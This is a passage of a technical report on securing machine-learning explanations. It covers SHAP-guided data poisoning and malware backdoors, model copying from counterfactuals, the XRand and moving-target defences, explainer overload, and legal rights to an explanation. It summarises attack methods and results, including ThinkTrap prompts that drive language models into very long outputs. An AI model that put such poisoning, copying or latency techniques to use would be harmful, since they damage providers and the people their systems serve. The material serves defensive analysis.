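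The poisoning experiments give a better comparison. One target was a detector that reads current and voltage measurements sent around a substation in the Sampled Values format. The attacker wanted attacks to pass as normal traffic and could add noise to eight features of the training data. The detector trained on clean data classified attacks as normal traffic 81 times. Noise in eight random features raised the count to 97, and noise in the eight features that SHAP ranked highest raised it to 194. The guided attack therefore added 113 errors, about seven times the 16 added by the random one. Overall accuracy stayed at about 99%.

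The same approach failed against a detector for a second substation protocol, the Manufacturing Message Specification. No method, guided or random, made the detector mistake any attack for normal traffic.

Another target was a neural network that sorts power signals into 17 classes, one for normal signals and 16 for different disturbances. The attacker added noise to 160 of the 640 features in the training data. The results show both kinds of harm, and the number after each ± is the standard deviation.

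| Features chosen by | Overall accuracy | Disturbed signals classed as normal |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 98.2% ± 0.8 | 26 ± 5 |
| Random choice | 69.5% ± 14.2 | 1,063 ± 743 |
| SHAP | 79.7% ± 9.1 | 1,056 ± 840 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 47.8% ± 20.8 | 189 ± 213 |
| LIME | 38.9% ± 10.2 | 141 ± 120 |

LIME was a much better guide than chance for an attacker who wants to make the system useless, while SHAP was worse than chance. For an attacker who wants disturbances to pass as normal, SHAP only matched chance.

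Sánchez Collado also tried a stealthier attack, adding noise only to the 43 features that both SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation ranked highly. Accuracy fell by just 1.1 percentage points, and the average number of disturbed signals classed as normal rose to 276. The standard deviation was 372, larger than the average, so it is unclear whether this is a useful compromise for an attacker. Sánchez Collado also did not test noise on 43 random features, so the result may not depend on using explanations to choose the features.

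In the attack on confidentiality, the attacker queried a detector of replayed commands to Siemens controllers in order to copy it. Sánchez Collado concludes that explanations sped up the copying and that the copy then made it easier to poison the original. An attack on confidentiality can therefore be the first stage of an attack on integrity or availability.

### What withholding explanations achieves

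An attacker who can train a substitute model can use explanations of that model if the provider refuses to release its own. Severi and colleagues tested this by using SHAP values from the neural network to poison the boosted-tree model, and vice versa. Both attacks worked.

Their results allow an estimate of how much the attacker loses. The table gives the share of marked malware that the boosted-tree model still caught when 1% of its training files were poisoned, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

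| What the attacker could change | SHAP values from the detector itself | SHAP values from a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features, freely chosen | 0.06% | about 18% |
| 17 features that keep programs working | 45% | 55% |
| The same 17 features, using values common in harmless files | 83% | about 89% |

Assuming detection was perfect before the attack, the attacker with a substitute kept about 82% of the attack's effect in the first two rows and 64% in the third. Withholding explanations therefore reduces the damage, but most of it remains.

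Only the first row is a close comparison. In the third, the substitute was trained on just a fifth of the training data, which also weakened the attack. In the second, the attacker who used the detector's own SHAP values computed them by querying the detector, so he didn't need the provider to supply explanations. Severi and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computing time. The provider would have to limit predictions as well as explanations to stop him.

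These figures could also understate the value of secrecy. The attacker always knew which features the detector used, and in the first row both models were trained on the same dataset. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks depend on knowing the features. Many features of a Windows file are easy to guess, but those used by a bank's model might not be, and a SHAP report normally lists a model's features by name. A provider whose model uses unusual features therefore has more to lose by releasing explanations than the table indicates.

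Cleaning the training data would help whether or not the attacker had seen an explanation. Severi and colleagues tried an isolation forest, a method for finding unusual records, on the 32 most important features. When the attacker had used rare or weakly informative values, it removed all 6,000 poisoned files and detection returned to 99%, but it also discarded more than 11,000 harmless files. When the attacker had copied common values, it found only 204 of the 6,000, but that stealthier attack did much less damage, as the third row shows.

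### Randomising the most important features

A provider may want to keep explanations available but make them less useful for building a backdoor. To build one, an attacker adds up the SHAP values from many files to find the features that point most strongly to harmless software. *XRAND* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2022) proposes randomly swapping some of these features with lower-ranked ones.

Suppose the provider wants to hide the top k features. Each of them keeps its place with probability

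p = e^β / (e^β + τ − 1),

and otherwise changes places with one of the next τ features. XRand favours swaps that do little harm to the explanation. The value of β depends on the privacy budget ε, and a smaller budget means more swapping. XRand then adjusts the explanation for each file to fit the new ranking while keeping it as close as possible to the model's behaviour. Because it makes the swaps once and keeps them, an attacker can't remove the noise by asking the same question repeatedly.

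Nguyen and colleagues tested XRand against the attack by Severi and colleagues, with τ set to 50. They hid as many features as the attacker's pattern contained, which was 10 for the boosted-tree model and 16 for the neural network. When the attacker poisoned 1% of the training data, XRand reduced the attack's success rate against the boosted-tree model from 77.8% to 10.2% at ε = 1. XRand reduced the success rate against the neural network to 5.3% at ε = 10.

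XRand's explanations appeared to stay faithful. When Nguyen and colleagues erased the 20% of features that each explanation ranked highest, the prediction changed about as much with XRand as with ordinary SHAP.

This test is too coarse to settle the question. A fifth of the 2,351 features is 470, but XRand reorders only about the top 60, so most of the features it moves would probably be erased either way. If all swaps did equal harm to the explanation, each feature that XRand is meant to hide would keep its place only about 2% of the time at ε = 1. XRand is designed to make the first few lines of an explanation unreliable, and an analyst usually reads those lines.

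XRand also protects only the explanations that the provider releases. It doesn't change the predictions, so an attacker can still use them to compute SHAP values, or explain a substitute model instead. In the experiments by Severi and colleagues, a substitute model was enough to get about 82% of marked malware past the detector. The pattern that marked the malware was larger than the one in the XRand test, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, an attacker facing XRand has good reason to ignore the provider's explanations.

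### Spreading importance across features

A provider can instead change the model so that knowing its most important features is less useful. Suppose a detector computes its score as a weighted sum of six features, two with weight 0.4 and four with weight 0.05. An attacker who can change two features by one unit each can move the score by 0.8. If all six weights were one sixth, the same changes would move it by 0.33. This protection works no matter where the attacker got the explanation.

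Sánchez Collado tested a defence of this kind on intrusion detection in a smart grid. In this moving-target defence, the defender keeps changing part of the system so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. The changes spread importance over more features and remove fragile correlations the model had relied on. Sánchez Collado reports that this made the detector significantly more robust with little overhead, while still providing explanations.

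The dissertation presents the defence as a demonstration for one kind of system, aimed at attacks on integrity. The defence may not suit every model. If only two features distinguish an attack from normal traffic, a detector that gives the other four equal weight will make more mistakes. Its explanations may also be less useful to the analyst, who would have to read six modest reasons instead of two strong ones.

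## What it means for explanations to be available

An analyst who gets six modest reasons for an alert may not know what to do with them, even if the explainer ran without errors and the report arrived on time. Whether she has an available explanation depends on the meaning of "available", which people use for at least four requirements that can fail separately.

### Four requirements

The explanation has to arrive in time. A ten-minute wait makes no difference to an applicant preparing an appeal but could hold up a radiologist's whole clinic.

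Computing explanations must not slow down predictions. If a lender runs SHAP on the same server that scores applications, a surge in requests for explanations can delay decisions for applicants who didn't ask for one.

An explanation is available only if the recipient can use it. A letter listing 20 SHAP values to four decimal places may mean nothing to a loan applicant, even if it arrives promptly. The lender's own developers might find the same list very helpful, so judging usability requires knowing who the reader is.

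Finally, the person entitled to the explanation has to be able to get it. If the lender posts its reasons in each customer's online account but closes the account of anyone it refuses, a refused customer can't read the reasons, even if they are clear and posted on time.

A lender that measures only whether explanations arrive on time can miss other failures. Suppose it refuses 1,000 people in a month and 100 of them cannot open their accounts. Of the other 900, 880 get their reasons in time, and 700 of those understand them well enough to act. The lender's server log records 98% of the explanations sent as on time, but only 70% of the refused applicants get one they can act on.

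### Delivered but meaningless

Suppose the applicant's letter reads "Your application did not meet our internal criteria." The sentence is true, nobody has altered it, and it arrived the same day, but it is useless to her. Security specialists could reasonably disagree about which property the lender has failed to protect.

The argument for calling it a failure of availability is that the U.S. Code defines availability as both access to information and use of it. An applicant who can't use the letter is no better off than one who never received it. The argument for calling it a failure of integrity is weaker. It relies on a broad sense of integrity, which an attacker violates by making a model misperform. On that reading, an explainer that explains nothing has also misperformed. But the lender may have designed its explainer to produce this sentence, in which case it is working as intended.

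The security researcher Donn Parker proposed a third answer in 1998. He added three properties to the usual triad, including utility, which means that information is useful for its purpose. His standard example is an encrypted file whose owner has lost the key. The file is confidential, intact and still on the disk, but its owner can't use it.

Parker's category, utility, fits the letter best, mainly because the lender has to fix the problem by changing what the letter contains and testing it on applicants. A faster server would only deliver the same sentence sooner, and a digital signature would only prove that it was genuine. However, organisations usually write their security policies around three properties, so nobody may end up responsible for a fourth. A provider that keeps to those three can put utility under availability, as long as it measures usefulness separately from delivery.

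An explanation can be accurate and still be useless. Fokkema and colleagues proved that an explanation that changes continuously with the applicant's data may have to leave some applicants without any direction for changing their outcome. The explainer and the delivery have both worked in such a case, so only a test of utility would catch the problem.

### The cost of one explanation

Computing exact SHAP values requires the average score for every subset of the features. A model with 20 features has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. If the explainer fills in missing features from 100 reference records, it may have to run the model 100 times for each subset, or about 105 million times in all.

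Kernel SHAP avoids most of this computation by sampling subsets. With 2,000 subsets and 100 reference records, it runs the model up to 200,000 times for one explanation. The number can be lower because the explainer may skip combinations it has already scored.

The table shows what this means for a model that takes a tenth of a millisecond per run.

| Output | Runs of the model | Time |
|---|---|---|
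| Prediction alone | 1 | 0.0001 seconds |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 5,000 | 0.5 seconds |
| SHAP, 2,000 subsets, 10 reference records | 20,000 | 2 seconds |
| SHAP, 2,000 subsets, 100 reference records | 200,000 | 20 seconds |
| Exact SHAP, 20 features, 100 reference records | 104,857,600 | 2.9 hours |

Some models take less computation to explain. The loan formula needs only three multiplications and no sampling, and decision trees have fast exact methods. For a neural network, computing a gradient takes roughly one extra pass. Reducing computation is therefore another argument for simple models, though a minor one compared with Rudin's.

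A provider without a shortcut can reduce computation only by accepting a different or less accurate explanation. Shrinking the reference file from 100 records to 10 cuts SHAP's computation by a factor of ten, but ten customers may represent the population badly. Sampling fewer subsets also saves computation but adds noise. The error is usually inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so dropping from 2,000 subsets to 500 saves three quarters of the work and roughly doubles the error.

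### How explanations could overload a service

Suppose the lender has one server that can run its model 10,000 times a second. Scoring ten applications a second uses 0.1% of its capacity. Three SHAP explanations a minute, at 200,000 model runs each, use all of it. To overload the server with prediction requests alone, an attacker would have to send 600,000 a minute, which almost any rate limit would stop.

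If four requests for explanations arrive each minute and the server can complete three, the queue grows by one a minute. After eight hours, 480 requests are waiting and a new one takes 2 hours and 40 minutes to reach the front. If predictions wait in the same queue, applicants wait just as long for a decision that takes a fraction of a millisecond to compute. Four honest customers a minute could cause this delay as easily as an attacker. The query limits that slow down model copying might not help, because four accounts that each send one request a minute look harmless.

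*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that make models slow or expensive to run and distinguishes them from ordinary denial of service. An ordinary attack floods a network with traffic, whereas a latency attack sends a request of normal size that makes the model do far more work than usual. Filters that count requests or measure their size may therefore let it through. The prediction often stays the same, so a provider that monitors only accuracy may not notice the attack.

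SHAP fits neither description neatly. The computation it needs depends mostly on settings the provider chose, so every request takes a lot of computation and an attacker gains little by crafting a special input. The computation other explainers need depends more on the input. An outward search for a counterfactual may take much longer for an applicant who is far from the boundary, and a language model determines the length of its own written reasoning.

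Gu and colleagues also distinguish between limiting the work that goes into a computationally heavy stage and limiting the results that come out. A lender that computes all 20 SHAP values but prints only the top three has limited only the results, so the letter is shorter but the server still runs the model 200,000 times. To protect the server, the lender has to cap the number of subsets, the number of reference records or the time allowed for a search.

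Whether extra work makes a service fail depends on the system around the model. Gu and colleagues list several conditions, including the slack before each deadline, whether delays accumulate, whether other tasks share the hardware, and what happens when a result is late. A lender that makes decisions on one server, generates explanations on another, and has weeks to send them can absorb a long queue, but a security team that reads an explanation before blocking each attack can't.

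A limited search found no published attack that targets an explainer's computational load. Gu and colleagues list seven sources of computational load that latency attacks exploit, such as early-exit networks and text generation, but do not include explainers. The danger described here is therefore inferred from arithmetic and from attacks on models themselves.

### Attacks that exhaust the model itself

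Shumailov and colleagues (2021) introduced sponge examples, inputs that make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. They reported that these inputs increased energy consumption by a factor of 10 to 200. If an input slowed every run of the lender's model tenfold, a 20-second explanation would take more than three minutes. But SHAP replaces many of the input's features before each run, which might remove whatever made the input slow. Nobody appears to have tested this.

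A model altered to run slowly would be a steadier threat, because it is slow on every input. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models, trained on data from wearable sensors, used more energy and took longer to respond. The evidence is thin, since some readings were so small that the measuring software recorded them as zero. Removing 10% of the neurons brought energy use and response time back down with little loss of accuracy.

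In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found prompts that made language models, including commercial ones based on GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, generate extremely long outputs. They measured the effect on a service by attacking their own 16-processor server. Five requests a minute, half of what many providers allow a customer, raised response times by up to 100 times and cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal. In extreme cases the service failed completely.

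A large commercial provider has far more hardware and may cut off long outputs, so this does not show that five requests a minute would cripple one. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) reports that most attacks of this type, which try to make the model itself do more work, "struggle in production environments". But it also proposes an attack on the software that schedules requests, so its finding does not mean that production services are safe.

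The lender can run SHAP later or on another machine, but a reasoning model has to write its reasoning before it answers, so an attack that prolongs the reasoning also delays the answer. Showing the customer only a summary doesn't prevent the delay, because the model still has to write the full reasoning first. Limiting the length of the reasoning protects the server, but it may cut the model off before it has solved a difficult problem.

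### Rights to an explanation in the EU

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation must normally answer within one month, but can extend this by two months for complex or numerous requests.

In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what the right to an explanation requires. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed the customer, by automated means, as insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a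 detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

That suggestion comes close to a counterfactual. A lender might follow it by telling the refused applicant that it would have approved her if her debt had been 2.25. It also means that publishing a model does not fulfil the duty if the people affected can't understand the model. The judgment treats utility as part of the right, although it does not use Parker's term.

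Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a second right, which lets people affected by a decision ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It applies when the decision relies on a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the list includes creditworthiness assessments. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so the right could help an applicant whose file a loan officer had also looked at.

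The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A lender that buys its scoring model from another firm still has to explain its refusals, so it needs a contract that entitles it to enough information to explain them.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not amend it or change that date. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems and most of the duties attached to them. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, confirms that the Act's general application date stayed the same, except for provisions with their own dates.

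In practice, though, few people may be able to use the right before 2 December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk does not apply until that date. One could argue that Article 86 has no high-risk systems to cover until then. A counterargument is that Annex III already names the systems, and that legislators who changed so many other dates would have changed the date for Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

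Another clause in the Omnibus supports the first reading. The Act will cover high-risk systems in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that started using its model in 2025 and never redesigns it may therefore stay outside Article 86 even after 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Neither text deals with Article 86 specifically, and a court could read them differently.

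Enforcement is another obstacle. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only a few member states, including Ireland, Italy and Latvia, had told the Commission which national authority would serve as their contact point. An applicant refused in autumn 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR, at least if the decision was fully automated.

### Notices from U.S. lenders

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, require lenders to notify applicants of a refusal, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. A lender cannot just say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The letter about "internal criteria" would therefore be inadequate as a statement of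 reasons, even if it arrived promptly.

The notice may be short. The official commentary on Regulation B says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lawful notice to the refused applicant could therefore list only "debt" and "income", without telling her that reducing her debt to 2.25 would get her the loan.

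The commentary also lets lenders with scoring systems pick the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below either the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed. The refused applicant loses 0.8 points for debt and 0.6 for income against the average for all applicants. Suppose the average for applicants who only just pass is (4, 2.75, 4), which gives a score of 0. Against that average, she loses 0.6 for income and only 0.2 for debt, and gains 0.2 for her years in work. The main reason for her refusal is therefore debt under the first method and income under the second.

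Bordt and colleagues could cite this as an example of discretion that the rules allow. A lender would find it harder to justify picking whichever comparison suited it for each applicant than choosing a method in advance and keeping to it.

### Trade secrets

A lender may object that an explanation would reveal its model. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the European Court of Justice held that a firm that believes the requested information contains trade secrets must give it to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that EU law does not permit a rule like Austria's, which let firms refuse access as a general rule when a trade secret was at stake.

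This procedure takes the decision away from the party that gains most from secrecy. It resembles giving an examiner confidential access to the model, except that the examiner also decides what the applicant receives. But it can be slow, and the applicant may lose her chance to appeal or buy a home while she waits.

A judge who looks at one letter may also underestimate the risk, because a single debt target of 2.25 seems harmless. Otto and colleagues proved that a competitor who collects a few suitable counterfactuals can recover the lender's whole boundary. The authority would therefore have to consider what the lender sends to everyone, not just one person's request.

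The U.S. notice avoids most of this conflict because it requires only a list of factors, without numbers, which is of little use to competitors or applicants. A target rounded to slow copying could be a reasonable compromise if the lender checks that it would still approve an applicant who reached the rounded target.

### When the explainer fails

An explainer can run out of time, crash, or fail to find a counterfactual the applicant could act on. The provider then has to delay the decision, simplify the explanation, pass the case to a person, or decide without an explanation. The best choice depends on how urgent the decision is and who would gain from making the explainer fail.

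An explanation can wait longer for a loan decision than in a medical emergency. A lender can hold back a refusal for a few days until the explanation is ready and still meet the U.S. deadline. But if it holds back every decision this way, anyone who overloads the explainer also stops the lending. The lender could instead tell the applicant the result at once and send the reasons later, provided it has kept her record, the model version, the reference data and any random numbers the explainer used. Without these, if the model has since been updated, the lender might explain a version that never assessed her. It also needs to protect the stored records from theft.

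A simpler explanation may be adequate if the provider knows how much accuracy it has lost. Suppose a complex model gives the applicant SHAP values of −0.8 for debt and −0.6 for income, each with a typical sampling error of 0.05. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the explainer has about a 0.2% chance of ranking income above debt. If it samples only a quarter as many subsets, the error doubles to 0.1 and the chance rises to about 8%. An attacker who can force the lender to use fewer subsets can therefore make its explanations less accurate without altering the explainer. The provider should set a minimum number of subsets and treat anything below it as a failure.

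Passing the case to a person works only if that person makes a fresh decision. A loan officer who reassesses the application can honestly give her own reasons. If she is told to justify the model's refusal, she has to guess why the model refused, and the applicant may get a false explanation even if nobody meant to deceive them. Staff time is also scarce. An officer who spends 20 minutes on each case would need 20 eight-hour days to clear the 480 requests that built up on the overloaded server in one day.

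Deciding without an explanation is easiest to defend when the decision favours the person or the stakes are low. The lender could approve applicants who qualify while the explainer is down and hold refusals until it recovers. It should not approve applicants just because the explainer is down, since an unqualified applicant could then get a loan by overloading the explainer. A malware detector, by contrast, should block a suspicious file at once and explain later, because otherwise an attacker could get past it by overloading the explainer.

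Whichever option the provider chooses, it should tell the recipient that the explanation is late, simplified or missing, instead of sending a generic one. It should also count these cases and let an examiner see the total, because a lender that would rather not explain its refusals has little reason to repair an explainer that often fails.

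## Security requirements for a deployed explanation system

An examiner can check whether a lender counts its missing explanations. She can check a promise that its explanations are "secure" only if it specifies a recipient, a property and a test. A specification for the loan service therefore has to begin by stating who receives which explanation.

### Who should receive what

Vargas and Canedo (2026), in *A Requirements Engineering Perspective on Explainability Privacy Trade-offs in Decision Support Systems*, asked eight professionals this question: a developer, a machine-learning engineer, a project manager, a product owner, a privacy specialist, a compliance specialist and two decision-makers. The group preferred explanations suited to the recipient's role over the fullest possible ones. One decision-maker wanted to follow the logic of a decision without seeing all the data, and the privacy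 specialist was uncomfortable with very detailed explanations of sensitive cases.

The group also separated trust from accountability. People need to understand an explanation when they read it to trust the decision, but to defend that decision in an audit years later, they need an unchanged explanation that they can trace back to it. The lender should therefore keep each explanation as it was sent, because one generated later might differ.

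This evidence is thin because Vargas and Canedo held one session of about an hour and 40 minutes with people from their own professional networks, none of whom took part as someone affected by an automated decision. The study supports giving different staff different explanations but offers little evidence about what a refused applicant needs. Participants also thought that explanations of a whole model threaten privacy less than explanations of single cases, but Naretto and colleagues measured cases in which a global surrogate revealed more about the training data than the original model did.

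*Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) divides the recipients similarly for a system that blocks suspicious card payments. Compliance officers need logs that reveal tampering, analysts need the features behind each alert, and engineers need enough technical detail to find faults. About 29 of every 100 flagged payments are legitimate, and analysts need to know why a payment was flagged in order to release it. The system has 200 milliseconds to prepare the data, score the payment and explain the result. A SHAP calculation that takes 20 seconds would take 100 times that long.

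Auditors need more than a plausible post-hoc explanation. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) accept that such an explanation may satisfy someone who wonders why a service robot took a longer route, but they argue that compliance work needs an explanation drawn from the decision process itself, together with an account of how the training data led to the model.

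The lender could divide its explanations as follows:

- The applicant gets a signed letter with the decision, the main reasons and a target she can act on.
- The loan officer gets SHAP values for assigned cases, all measured against one approved reference file.
- The auditor gets the formula, the records of past decisions, an account of how the lender derived the formula, and permission to submit test cases.
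- The developer gets full technical output for invented applications, and sees a real case only when a fault requires it.

According to Pachl and colleagues, most published attacks on explanations assume knowledge of the model's design, its weights and the explanation method. The limit on developers matters because they already have this knowledge, while an outsider would have to obtain it.

Writers disagree about which EU law governs the applicant's letter. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) counts credit scoring among the high-risk systems for which the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that this right does not apply to credit scoring. It finds the EU's Consumer Credit Directive clearer because that law applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated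 processing. Under either law, it is sensible for the letter to give true reasons and a usable target.

### The specification

The table lists one confidentiality (C), one integrity (I) and one availability (A) requirement for each recipient. The time limits and quantities are choices for this example, and another lender could set different ones.

| Recipient | Requirement | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
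| Applicant, C | Only she and authorised staff can open her report | Login, permission for each record, encryption | Try to open 1,000 reports from the wrong accounts; every attempt must fail |
| Applicant, I | The explanation comes from the model version that made the decision | A signed record of the application, model version and reference file | Recompute 300 letters; all must match |
| Applicant, A | A letter she can act on arrives within five working days | A separate queue for explanations, and post for closed accounts | Track every refusal to delivery; ask 100 readers what they would change |
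| Loan officer, C | The officer can open only assigned cases | Role-based access, with a log of every opening | Request unassigned cases |
| Loan officer, I | SHAP values use the approved reference file | A digital signature on the file | Substitute an altered file; the explainer must refuse to run |
| Loan officer, A | A report opens within two seconds, even at busy times | Calculation in advance | Send ten times the usual number of requests; time the reports and the decisions |
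| Auditor, C | The formula and customers' records stay on the lender's premises | A secure workstation and a duty of confidentiality | Try to copy a record to another device |
| Auditor, I | The model under test is the model in use | A published commitment to the model | Recompute letters that applicants supply |
| Auditor, A | The auditor can run 10,000 test cases in a week | A separate query allowance | Run 10,000 cases before the audit starts |
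| Developer, C | Developers see no customer's data by default | Invented applications; approval that expires for real ones | Plant fake customer records and search developers' files for them |
| Developer, I | No developer can change the live model, explainer or reference file alone | Approval by a second person | Try to release a change with one approval |
| Developer, A | Developers can restore the last correct explainer within four hours | Stored copies of every version | Practise the recovery twice a year |

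The number of letters to recompute depends on how rare an error the lender wants to catch. If 1% of letters explain the wrong model, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one such letter. The auditor should get some letters directly from applicants, since a dishonest lender could supply only the ones that match. A matching letter does not prove that the model is fair, so the auditor still needs test cases. A proof of the kind ExpProof generates would let an applicant check for herself that her letter explains the committed model.

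The lender also has to score every rounded target before it sends the letter. A debt target of 2.25 should round down to 2.2, because at 2.3 the applicant would score −0.04 and fail again. Income targets should round up.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* lists stability under small changes among the properties that evaluators can test, and stability is easy to test with the loan formula. If an officer corrects an applicant's debt by 0.1, the SHAP value for debt should change by exactly 0.08. If it changes by more, someone has also changed the formula or the reference file, and the system can raise an alarm.

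### Which control closes which path

Attackers can obtain an explanation by querying the service, computing one themselves, taking someone's report, using privileged access or downloading a global model. Oksuz and colleagues ask anyone who claims a defence to name the asset it protects and the access path it blocks. The following table does this for the loan service.

| Control | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
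|---|---|---|
| Less detailed explanations | Direct queries; it also limits what a stolen letter reveals | Explanations that attackers compute, privileged access, released global models |
| Query limits tied to a verified identity | Direct queries, and attackers' own calculations if the limit also covers decisions | Groups of accomplices, stolen reports, privileged access, released global models |
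| Encryption, access rules and deletion dates for reports | Theft and interception of reports | Reports that applicants share, and the other four paths |
| Restricted developer access | Misuse of internal tools and data | Everything an outsider can do |
| Privacy review before the release of a global model | Leaks from the released model | The other four paths, and any flaw that the review misses |

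Explanations that attackers compute for themselves are the hardest to control, because the lender has to limit its predictions too. Suppose the lender stops showing scores and returns only "approved" or "refused". An attacker can still find the debt at which the decision changes by repeatedly halving a range of 0 to 10, which locates it to within 0.01 in ten applications. Three such points fix the boundary closely, so he needs about 30 applications, compared with four when he could see scores. If the lender allows each verified person five applications a year, he needs six people to finish within a year. Lenders check identities anyway, which makes accomplices harder to find here than on a website that asks only for an email address.

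Outputs that seem harmless separately can leak more when combined. Neither a letter that gives an exact debt target of 2.25 nor a web page that shows a score of −0.6 reveals the weight on debt by itself, but an applicant who has both can divide the missing 0.6 points by the required reduction of 0.75 to get the weight, 0.8. The lender should test its service by attacking it with everything one person can collect, including the letter, the web page and any information the call centre gives by phone.

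The evidence for these controls is uneven. Oksuz and colleagues cite direct tests for several ways of altering explanations. They describe the evidence on query limits as partial or indirect, and they class the access and retention rules for explanation reports as proposals. Encryption and permissions have a long track record elsewhere in computing, so the lack of a study testing them on explanations is a weak reason to doubt them. The right retention period is less certain because it depends on how long applicants and auditors need the reports.

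### Where requirements conflict

In a presentation on trustworthy AI, Vassilev, lead author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, gives explainability and resistance to attack as an example of two qualities that nobody can maximise at once. He leaves each organisation to set its own priorities. People who hold the three different views on releasing explanations would set them differently.

| Conflict | Restrict explanations | Release and protect them | Replace post-hoc explanations |
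|---|---|---|---|
| Noise against faithfulness | Remove the numbers | Add noise only if the main reasons survive it | Add none, and give exact reasons from a simple model |
| Several counterfactuals against copying | Offer one target or none | Offer several and count each one against the query limit | Publish the formula and pay its developer another way |
| Query limits against auditing | Admit only an official examiner | Give auditors their own allowance | Let examiners test the model freely |
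| Logs against privacy | Keep little and delete it early | Encrypt the records and delete them once disputes have closed | Keep only the application and the model version |

**Noise and faithfulness.** Suppose the lender adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the applicant's SHAP values for debt and income, −0.8 and −0.6, to protect her finances if someone steals the report. The report would then wrongly show income instead of debt as her main reason about 24% of the time. A thief who knows the formula could still estimate her finances well by dividing each value by its weight, with a typical error of 0.33 for income and 0.25 for debt.

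Noise is a poor choice for this lender. A letter that lists debt and income in order, without values, reveals less to a thief and always gives the correct order. The letter can still include the debt target, although anyone who reads the target and knows the formula learns how the applicant's income relates to her years in work. Noise might offer a better balance for a lender with a more complex model. Oksuz and colleagues cite tests in which Allana and Dara added noise to feature scores and measured attack success, faithfulness and the model's accuracy together. A lender should measure at least attack success and faithfulness before relying on noise.

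**Counterfactuals and copying.** *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes counterfactuals as the explanations closest to what a rejected applicant can use, and also the most useful for gaming the model. Each of the refused applicant's three options (0.75 less debt, 1 more income or 3 more years in work) adds 0.6 points, so a letter that lists them all gives an attacker the ratio of the weights:

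0.6/1 : −0.6/0.75 : 0.6/3 = 3 : −4 : 1.

An attacker who combines that ratio with any one of the targets gets the lender's whole boundary from a single letter. Rounding the debt target to 2.2 hardly helps, because the attacker then gets a ratio of 3 : −3.75 : 1.

The lender could drop the advice to work for 3 more years, which is the least useful to someone who needs a loan now. This would hide the weight the model gives to years in work, although an attacker could still uncover it by getting a second letter for an application with a different work history. An attacker can also submit the counterfactual as a new application. Oksuz and colleagues describe DualCF, in which Wang and colleagues asked for a counterfactual of each counterfactual. The answers came from both sides of the decision boundary, and copying the model took fewer queries than with ordinary counterfactuals.

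A lender using a formula this simple cannot both give applicants useful targets and keep the boundary secret from a determined competitor. The applicant's need should come first, because a competitor willing to file 30 applications can find the boundary without any letters.

**Query limits and audits.** The official auditor already has the formula, so a query limit would only slow down her work. Limits are harder to set for an outside tester, such as a journalist. In Le Merrer and Trédan's German Credit experiment, a tester needed 107 matched pairs, or 214 decisions, while the attacker needs only about 30 decisions to copy the loan formula. Any limit that permits the journalist's test would therefore also let an attacker copy the formula, so the lender has to decide whom to trust. A large neural network takes far more queries to copy, so a few hundred decisions would reveal much less about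 it.

A separate allowance also lets the lender identify which requests come from the auditor, so a dishonest lender could answer them with a fairer model. The published commitment makes this harder, and letters collected from real applicants provide a check that does not rely on the auditor's account.

The records an auditor needs to recompute a letter include the application itself, so anyone who steals the log can read the application directly, without reconstructing it from SHAP values.

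Storing only a hash of each application would not keep the applications secret. A hash is a short string computed from the data that nobody can reverse directly, but applications to this lender are easy to guess. If income and debt run from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, and years in work from 0 to 40, there are 101 × 101 × 41 = 418,241 possible applications. A computer can hash them all in seconds and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the lender has to add a long secret random number to each application before hashing it, and store that number with the application.

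After the dispute period ends, the lender deletes the application and the random number. The hash stays, so the log has no gaps, but the hash no longer reveals anything about the applicant. She can keep her signed letter and still use the lender's public key to confirm that it is genuine. The auditor can no longer recompute the reasons in the letter, so it is better to set the deletion date after the regular audit. A simple model also shortens the log, because the loan formula always gives the same reasons for the same application and reference file.

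### What law and standards say about explanations

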